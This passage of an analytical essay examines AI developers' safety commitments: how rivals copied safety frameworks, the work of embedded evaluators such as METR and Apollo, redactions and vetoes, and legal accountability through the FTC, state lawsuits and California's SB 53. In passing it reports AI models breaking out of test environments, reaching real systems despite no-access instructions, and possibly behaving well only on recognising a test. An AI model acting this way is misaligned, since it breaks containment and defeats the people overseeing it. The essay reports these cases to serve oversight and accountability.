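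If the cost of safeguards in the model rises to 30 while the reputation is still worth 20, real safety has a net payoff of −10, and a developer does better by making no safety claims at all. Better detection can stop companies from pretending to be safe, but it cannot make real safety worth the cost. The history of Anthropic's scaling policy fits this pattern. Anthropic met the ASL-3 standard alone at what it called a reasonable cost, but it no longer promises to meet the costlier standards on its own.

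Competition works best on faults that customers can see. In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler gives the example of a model that behaves in an untrustworthy way. Users complain, and the chief executive may promise fixes even on a Sunday. The chance that such a fault will be exposed is close to 100 per cent. If only a skilled terrorist would find a weakness, customers may not learn of it until it is too late.

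### What rivals have copied

| Practice | When Anthropic adopted it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a finished chatbot | Summer 2022 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Safety framework | September 2023 | OpenAI followed in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, Meta in February 2025 and xAI in August 2025 |
| Filters against help with biological weapons, under ASL-3 | May 2025 | Some companies use similar filters, according to Anthropic |
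| Permanent outside evaluators | September 2026 | OpenAI promised the same at once and announced a limited pilot in November 2026 |

Safety frameworks are Anthropic's favourite example. In an earlier version of its scaling policy, Anthropic wrote that it hoped the policy would be "a prototype for other companies", and Williams and Freund count eleven that have since adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. Anthropic was the first company to adopt such a framework, but METR introduced the concept in 2023.

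Adler objects that the frameworks spread slowly. Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, and he remarks that if this is a race to the top, "it's not a very fast one". He calls the difficulty of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the "adoption problem", which is serious because a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe. Mistral and DeepSeek still have no framework. Companies that did publish one often copied the form more than the content, since the median framework scored only 18 per cent in the comparison of all twelve.

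Anthropic does not name the companies or give dates, so its claim about filters is harder to assess. Other companies also influence Anthropic. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that they sometimes "do something great and we follow them".

Rivals responded much faster to the promise of outside evaluators. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company permanently. They would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Sam Altman pledged that day that OpenAI would do the same, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Three days later Rubio-Licht reported that OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that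 would require embedded evaluators.

Altman's pledge required nothing of OpenAI on the day he made it. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz was glad that credible partners would do useful work, but agreed that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment to employee-level access.

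OpenAI calls the pilot a "first phase," so it could still grow into what Altman promised. Outsiders can also measure how far it falls short, partly because OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work. In the model's terms, that agreement raises the chance of exposure, though OpenAI had already received credit for the pledge two months earlier.

### Imitation or government pressure?

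Rivals may also have copied these practices because governments were asking for them, as Dubach suggests. The dates support this for many of the safety frameworks. The White House collected its pledges two months before Anthropic published its policy. The British government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and OpenAI published its framework the following month. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. METR (2025) notes that IBM and Samsung published similar documents in response to the Seoul commitments.

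The strongest case for direct imitation is OpenAI in 2023, because it was Anthropic's closest competitor and no government had set it a deadline. For most of the later companies, the Seoul commitments better explain when they published, but they explain less well why the documents are so similar. Governments could have asked companies to manage catastrophic risk through insurance, licences or public inspections. The Seoul text instead called for thresholds and a plan for what to do on reaching them, which Anthropic had already shown a company could write.

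Much the same is true of embedded evaluators. When Anthropic made its promise, Jacob Coxon had just resigned and OpenAI's agents had been involved in several alarming incidents, so both companies were under pressure to act. Amodei's essay gave them a specific step to take, which he compared to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI later presented its pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and, Mowshowitz notes, did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The accord, signed 17 days after that pledge, put little pressure on the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

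Anthropic could reasonably count government adoption as a success, because it had always hoped its policy would inform regulation. But government adoption is weaker evidence that customers and recruits reward safety strongly enough to change an industry. If most companies acted because of a summit deadline, the market may have contributed very little.

### Copying in the other direction

Competition can also lower standards. Anthropic and OpenAI have each adopted exceptions to their commitments based on what rivals do, and Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pause commitment. Meta's thresholds also depend on rivals, because they consider how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Under that wording, a danger that a rival's model already creates may not count against Meta's model.

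Developers can avoid this kind of wording. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biological weapons by comparing the help a model gives with the help available from 2021 tools. Because that baseline is fixed, rivals' later releases do not change the threshold or make a new model look safer. A separate clause may still let OpenAI weaken its safeguards.

Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding new forms of openness. Holden Karnofsky hopes other companies will adopt the full set of changes. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he defends the changes as right for reducing AI risk, including at other companies "if they make similar changes". A rival could more easily drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did, than produce long Risk Reports like those Anthropic introduced in the same revision.

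Version 3.0 also makes a promise that works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top and want other companies to make the same promise. They also point out that Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals lacked them, but now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals have stronger ones or if it has a clear lead. A promise to match has no effect if every company waits for another to go first.

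This reverse movement refutes the most ambitious version of the strategy, in which rewards from customers and staff would get the whole industry safely through the most dangerous stages of AI. Anthropic does not seem to have claimed that much. Adler credits it with never having said, as far as he knows, that a race to the top is sufficient, though he thinks media coverage sometimes suggests it. In 2023 Anthropic already expected to need help from governments eventually. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned in Perrigo's article that voluntary policies "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments had to back them up.

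The race to the top does work in a more modest form, in which rivals copy practices that are cheap, visible and easy to describe, and governments can then turn them into requirements. Costly, hidden practices weren't worth copying without outsiders able to check them and a minimum that no competitor could undercut. Adler calls setting that minimum "lifting up the floor". Amodei now largely agrees, since he asks governments to require other developers to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. He also recognizes that this may be slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

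Not every failure should be blamed on a missing condition, though. The strategy would be in serious trouble if outsiders could reliably check safeguards, the law set minimum standards, and companies still competed only to meet those standards as cheaply as possible. California's law and the first embedded evaluators are too new to show whether that will happen.

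## What can outside evaluators verify?

Competition on safety rewards real safety only if outsiders have a good chance of exposing a developer that fakes it. Customers can't do that by reading a safety page, so somebody has to look inside the company. External verification means that people the developer does not control check its safety claims, with enough access to discover if they are false.

Suppose a developer promises never to release a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous pathogen, and asks a group of scientists to confirm that it keeps the promise. The public can rely on their verdict only if five conditions hold:

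- They have access to the model without its safety filters, and to the company's own test results.
- They have the expertise to notice a weak test, such as one in which the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test.
- They are independent, so failing the model would not cost them income or future work.
- They have the freedom to publish a bad result in their own words.
- The company has a duty to respond, by fixing the problem or explaining publicly why it will not.

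Scientists with full access but no right to publish can only act as consultants to the company. If they can publish but the company doesn't have to respond, it can wait until people lose interest.

Access also has to begin early. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research (2026) argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that this is too late. Companies use their models internally long before release, and a model could do serious damage at that stage. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can learn from the model alone. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so no test of a finished version could have caught it.

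### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times before it got close access. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, and METR found in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this argument did not adequately support the claim. METR (2026) published this verdict in May, along with an updated review that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

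In September, METR (2026) made a preliminary assessment of how much Claude Mythos 5.1 could contribute to AI research. METR had the expertise, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the draft before METR approved the final text, so METR did not fully control the wording.

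By then METR had begun a much deeper investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because AI that improves AI could make models dangerous faster than people can build safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

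On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

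### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's scaling policy contains an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic reaches this threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

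Anthropic's public Risk Report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read a private version, in which the company was less sure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

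In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning. A company whose research has doubled in speed has less time to prepare for dangerous models, but may not have built them yet.

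Readers can follow METR's reasoning about the threshold better than its reasoning about risk. METR was free to share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them.

An outsider with only the public report could not have known that Anthropic was privately less certain. But even with all its access, METR could not say definitely whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, nobody can be sure it is above 2. METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 per cent of the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, and people could argue about whether to compare that figure or the total with the threshold.

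The answer matters because Anthropic's remaining promises to delay can apply if AI progress speeds up dramatically. They also depend on what competitors have, so crossing that threshold would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop.

Anthropic did not contest METR's findings. Days before METR published them, the company had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has. On 4 December, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

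### What readers have to take on trust

When the committee asked why Anthropic had made the redactions, White answered that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. White declined to give the committee the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible, because rivals would want to know what speeds up AI research. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and readers would struggle to tell the two cases apart. METR reduced this problem by securing the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

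Readers still have to trust METR on some of its most alarming conclusions. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted material on this point, which Mowshowitz (2026) regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The British government's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could read the evidence in confidence and tell the committee whether the redactions were justified. Parliament would still not see the evidence, but it would no longer depend on Anthropic's description of what it had removed.

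### From a veto to a desk in the office

Redaction does less harm than a veto, which can hide the reviewers' conclusions as well as their evidence. Anthropic could have redacted any part of METR's lighter review of another part of the August report, about whether its models might work against the company, or vetoed its publication, but did neither. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October and relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions.

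In one part of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic made an argument consisting of eight claims, the first being that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Reviewers who have only the report can check whether such claims support the conclusion, but not whether they are true. Anthropic also included a review of that part by Claude, which may have the expertise but is not independent.

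A veto also skews the set of reviews that get published. If an evaluator writes ten reviews, three of them damning, and the company blocks two of those three, the public sees one damning review out of eight. The company then seems to fail about 13 per cent of the time instead of 30. A veto hurts even a company that never uses it, because readers can't be sure that no reviews were blocked.

On 15 October Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that their access is comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain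 kinds of sensitive information. METR agreed to the terms of the 20 October review before this announcement and expects better terms in future.

How much evaluators can learn under the new arrangement depends partly on what "employee-like access" means, because Anthropic's policy lets it give many employees only an edited version of its risk assessments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had promised evaluators stronger access, equal to that of the company's own risk-assessment teams. He wanted them to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted by Rubio-Licht). An evaluator with only an ordinary engineer's access might not be able to do that.

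### What other developers have accepted

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the other signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes the pledge, a company could satisfy it with an auditor who has little access and doesn't publish any findings.

OpenAI went further in its November agreements with four outside evaluators, and Mowshowitz reproduces many of the terms. Apollo will test four claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to undermine their developers and that no model attempted this during internal use. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and will set its own priorities within agreed limits. Testing only a finished model could not answer these questions.

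The agreement with Apollo is more restrictive about publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitoring system to meet a deadline, and no record of this survives. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

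| Arrangement | Main evidence | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Anthropic's data and answers, plus a few METR tests | Could edit the text, which METR then approved |
| METR on misalignment, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | Could redact or veto, but did neither |
| METR on automated research, November 2026 | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact any non-public information |
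| METR staff at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Access like an employee's | No veto, but can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Can request redactions and decline to confirm what staff say |

Google and xAI have offered outsiders less. METR lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon as participants in its trial risk assessments, but not xAI. Google's best-known contribution is Hassabis's proposal for a standards body. Rubio-Licht reports that the proposal prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release.

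A shared body could make testers more independent, because no single company could choose a friendly one or drop an awkward one. But if the body tested models only before release, it would miss the dangers that Apollo says arise earlier. If the companies funded and governed the body, they could control it together.

In September Musk suggested that the leading companies, including three or four Chinese ones, test each other's models before release. Competitors have the expertise, and they have good reason to look hard for faults, unlike evaluators who hope to be invited back. But they also have reason to exaggerate the faults they find, and few companies would give a rival the access that METR had at Anthropic.

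### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Even an excellent evaluation achieves little if the company ignores it. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of how companies had responded to evaluations. They collected 449 reports issued by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about a particular model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. They judged that 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

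For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented publicly. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, and only one case led to binding action.

The 25 documented responses to the 179 serious warnings are a minimum, so companies did not necessarily ignore the other 86 per cent. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid advertising it to attackers. It may also have found the problem itself, or heard about it from several people and credited none of them. If companies had quietly fixed half of the other 154 problems, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57 per cent, and the public record would look the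 same.

In Anthropic's reply to METR, White mentions voluntary steps towards Amodei's principles but no safeguard that Anthropic added because of METR's findings, so the letter would not count as a response under the Belfer researchers' definition. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay at around the same time. METR's work may have influenced that decision, but nobody outside the company can tell.

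Outsiders cannot verify a fix they don't know about, and a company that wanted credit for one could easily have said what it did and why. Casper and his colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently act on evaluators' findings. They compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for getting access, responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes.

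AI developers could be required to respond to evaluators' findings, much as the US Secretary of Transportation must respond to the National Transportation Safety Board. The Board investigates accidents but cannot make rules. When it sends the Secretary a recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Under a similar rule, AI developers could still reject a finding, but the public would see which findings they had rejected. Laws such as California's now require developers to publish some safety documents, which is different from requiring them to answer an evaluator.

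Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. She wants standards for measurement, ways to report failures to the people they affect, and mandatory repairs. She warned that testing could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise".

### Auditors by invitation

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic invited METR and negotiated the terms, and that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be gentle. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR takes no payment for these reviews, but several developers give it access and free use of models, which it also uses for its other research.

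METR's record is good evidence that this has not made it timid. It found Anthropic's case inadequate in May, and in November it questioned the company's public account of its own threshold. Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR deeper access after the May criticism.

Goodfire's independence at OpenAI is more doubtful. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, and it plans to publish some findings, but the work is closer to consulting than to verification.

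A company can weaken the objection by letting somebody else choose the evaluators. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can do this but had not requested an outside review when the August report came out, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Using several evaluators also helps. Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Nobody can repeat METR's work on acceleration without the data that Anthropic withheld.

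Developers also invite evaluators to review only certain questions. METR's reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that the most serious disclosure was in the part about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic introduced its filters to prevent help with biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on these contractors' conversations until April 2026.

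### The price of letting people look

The public learned about the missing filters because Anthropic disclosed the lapse. The company deserves criticism for it, since some conversations went without that protection. But another developer could have had the same gap for just as long, published no risk report and received no bad press. Mowshowitz had doubted that Anthropic's Risk Reports would be worth much, and changed his mind because the company revealed alarming things that it did not have to. He added that his new view assumed Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst, which evaluators inside the company are well placed to check.

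METR's findings also brought alarming coverage. On the day METR published them, Scripps News carried an Associated Press story headlined *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A developer that kept METR out would have given it no internal figures to publish, however fast its research was going. Judging companies by the number of alarming stories about them would therefore be too hard on those that let outside evaluators in.

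Critics can correct for this by asking every developer the same questions. For example, a journalist could ask xAI how much AI speeds up its research and how many of its conversations run without filters, and report a refusal to answer as prominently as a bad number.

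## Can the law hold developers to their own words?

A journalist can report that xAI refused to answer a question, but only someone with legal powers can make it answer. Officials can hold developers to their safety promises under two kinds of law. Deception law lets them act against a company that misleads people, so it mainly affects companies that have made claims. Framework laws, which are much newer, require every large developer to publish a safety policy and follow it.

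If two companies release the same dangerous model, one against its published policy and the other with no policy, officials might have a case under deception law against the first company but usually not against the second. Under a framework law, the second company would be breaking the law before it released anything.

### The precedent of privacy policies

American websites began to post privacy policies in the 1990s, though few laws required them to. Many companies posted them to reassure customers and to persuade Congress that a privacy law was unnecessary. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, could enforce these policies anyway, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) sets out the test for deception: a material claim, omission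 or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people choose.

*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, describes how companies' voluntary privacy policies became binding in practice. Nearly every company the FTC accused settled, so judges decided very few of the cases. But privacy lawyers studied the settlements as closely as court rulings and advised their clients accordingly.

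In 2010 Google launched a social network, Buzz, inside its email service and exposed some users' most frequent contacts to the public. Its privacy policy had promised to ask for consent before using people's information for a new purpose. Google settled the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) charges in 2011 without paying a fine, because the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, Google accepted 20 years of independent privacy audits and an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices again. The FTC then accused Google of violating that order by telling users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not track them by default, and tracking them anyway. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million, at the time the largest penalty for violating an FTC order.

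A similar order against an AI developer might matter more than any fine, because it would turn a safety promise that the company could rewrite at will into a legal duty. Outside auditors would check compliance for decades.

However, a company that fears a charge of deception does best with a vague policy. If a website promises never to sell email addresses, it is in trouble if it sells even one, but it could sell thousands under a policy saying it "may share information with trusted partners". Broad permissions also help. In March 2012 Google replaced more than 60 privacy policies with one that let it combine users' information across its services, which was roughly what had got it into trouble over Buzz.

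Solove and Hartzog think the FTC partly overcame this problem. It considered what customers would reasonably expect as well as a policy's literal words, and it measured promises of "reasonable" security against common industry practice. The second approach would be harder to apply to xAI's promise to release only models whose risks are "acceptable", because developers have not yet settled on a common practice for the most dangerous capabilities.

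### The FTC investigates AI developers

The FTC has been interested in what AI companies tell the public since at least 2023, when it demanded that OpenAI hand over its public statements about its products' abilities and risks, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency has done less under President Trump to police what AI products can do, but it still pursues companies that make false claims about them. This policy encourages companies to claim less, because doing so lets them avoid much of the remaining enforcement.

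On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the FTC requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make top executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed only that the subpoenas concerned possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

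The FTC has not said that it is investigating broken safety commitments. But with both sets of documents, its lawyers could compare what each company told customers with what its staff knew. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) gives the example of a sales presentation that tells a business customer that AI agents will run in "contained" environments. Companies need a reasonable basis for an objective claim like this before they make it. In July, Anthropic found that Claude models had got into three organisations' real systems during tests in which the models' instructions said they had no internet access. Those instructions were not advertising, but the FTC might have a case if Anthropic had told customers the same thing.

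Most safety commitments are not much like advertising. A promise to pause development doesn't describe how well a chatbot works, and the FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to affect what customers bought. The people who relied most on Anthropic's pause commitment were probably recruits and legislators, whom consumer law was not designed to protect. The company's safety brand is a better basis for a case, because businesses may well choose Claude partly for its reputation for safety. But "we take safety seriously" is much harder to disprove than a claim that outside experts tested a particular model.

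The FTC can also act against unfair practices that involve no deception or broken promise, so it could pursue a developer that had never mentioned safety. As Brinsa explains, it must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. General anxiety about advanced AI would not be enough, so a company that took a terrible risk but happened to cause no injury might not be held liable.

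Deception law also gives officials a lot of power to decide what a company promised. In July 2026 the FTC proposed treating it as deceptive for an AI company to steer its system's answers away from what users would reasonably expect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in a public comment that the agency "selectively exaggerates and minimizes what AI companies have promised consumers". The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. A federal court has already ruled that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic has an interest in presenting scrutiny as persecution, but officials who dislike a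 company could easily look harder for its broken promises than for anyone else's.

### Eight states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under its own consumer protection laws. The main charge, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), is that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose risks it knew about. The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. The Florida Attorney General, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings while promoting the product.

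The harms in these cases are mostly to individual users. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports Iowa's allegations that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT has protections for children and that the company will keep improving them. These allegations don't depend on the Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophes such as biological attacks. Some of the states also asked for limits on self-improving AI unless its developers can show that it shares human values. A judge would have to connect that remedy to a misleading statement about ChatGPT, which could be difficult.

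*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced the suit by quoting Sam Altman's remark that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. The remark was candid, so it is odd evidence for a case about deception, but it could help the states show that OpenAI knew about harms that it played down elsewhere.

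OpenAI's spokesperson said the company wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That position serves OpenAI's interests as a defendant, but it is also a fair criticism of deception law, because a court order against OpenAI would make ChatGPT safer without affecting a rival with the same faults. The states may have chosen OpenAI more for its size than for its safety claims, since it has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the lawsuits. Levy notes that when Meta settled a similar case over Facebook and Instagram in August, it quickly urged its competitors to adopt the same safety measures.

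### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares must also not mislead investors. Shareholders could sue over a broken safety promise if the share price fell and they said they had relied on the promise.

Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 leaves investors who read it little room to claim later that the company had promised to pause. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that some people inside the company shared this concern, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.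 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow down on its own.

Warnings like these protect a company only if they are complete. In 2021, a US appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing privacy failures as something that might happen when it already knew of one. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing mentions models that escaped their test environments, so the company appears to have avoided that mistake in describing its testing.

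Mowshowitz thinks the filing still understates both the danger and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Understating the sacrifice is legally convenient, since investors rarely sue a company for being more careful than it said it would be.

Courts also tend to excuse aspirational language. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's code of ethics, shareholders claimed that the code had misled them. The same appeals court rejected their claim in 2017, saying that such a code expresses aspirations and does not assure investors that everyone follows it. Anthropic could make the same argument about the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

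### Laws that require a safety policy

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to make public statements about safety, whereas deception law only penalizes misleading ones. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, test their models against them, protect the model weights and decide whether to release a model.

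The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. SB 53 protects staff who report dangers. It also forbids the company to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule is not limited to statements that might mislead consumers.

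Legislators left the content of the framework almost entirely to the developer. A company can change its framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Of the five tests of a fair revision, this requirement helps with openness, but the law doesn't require advance notice or a replacement of similar strength to the old rule.

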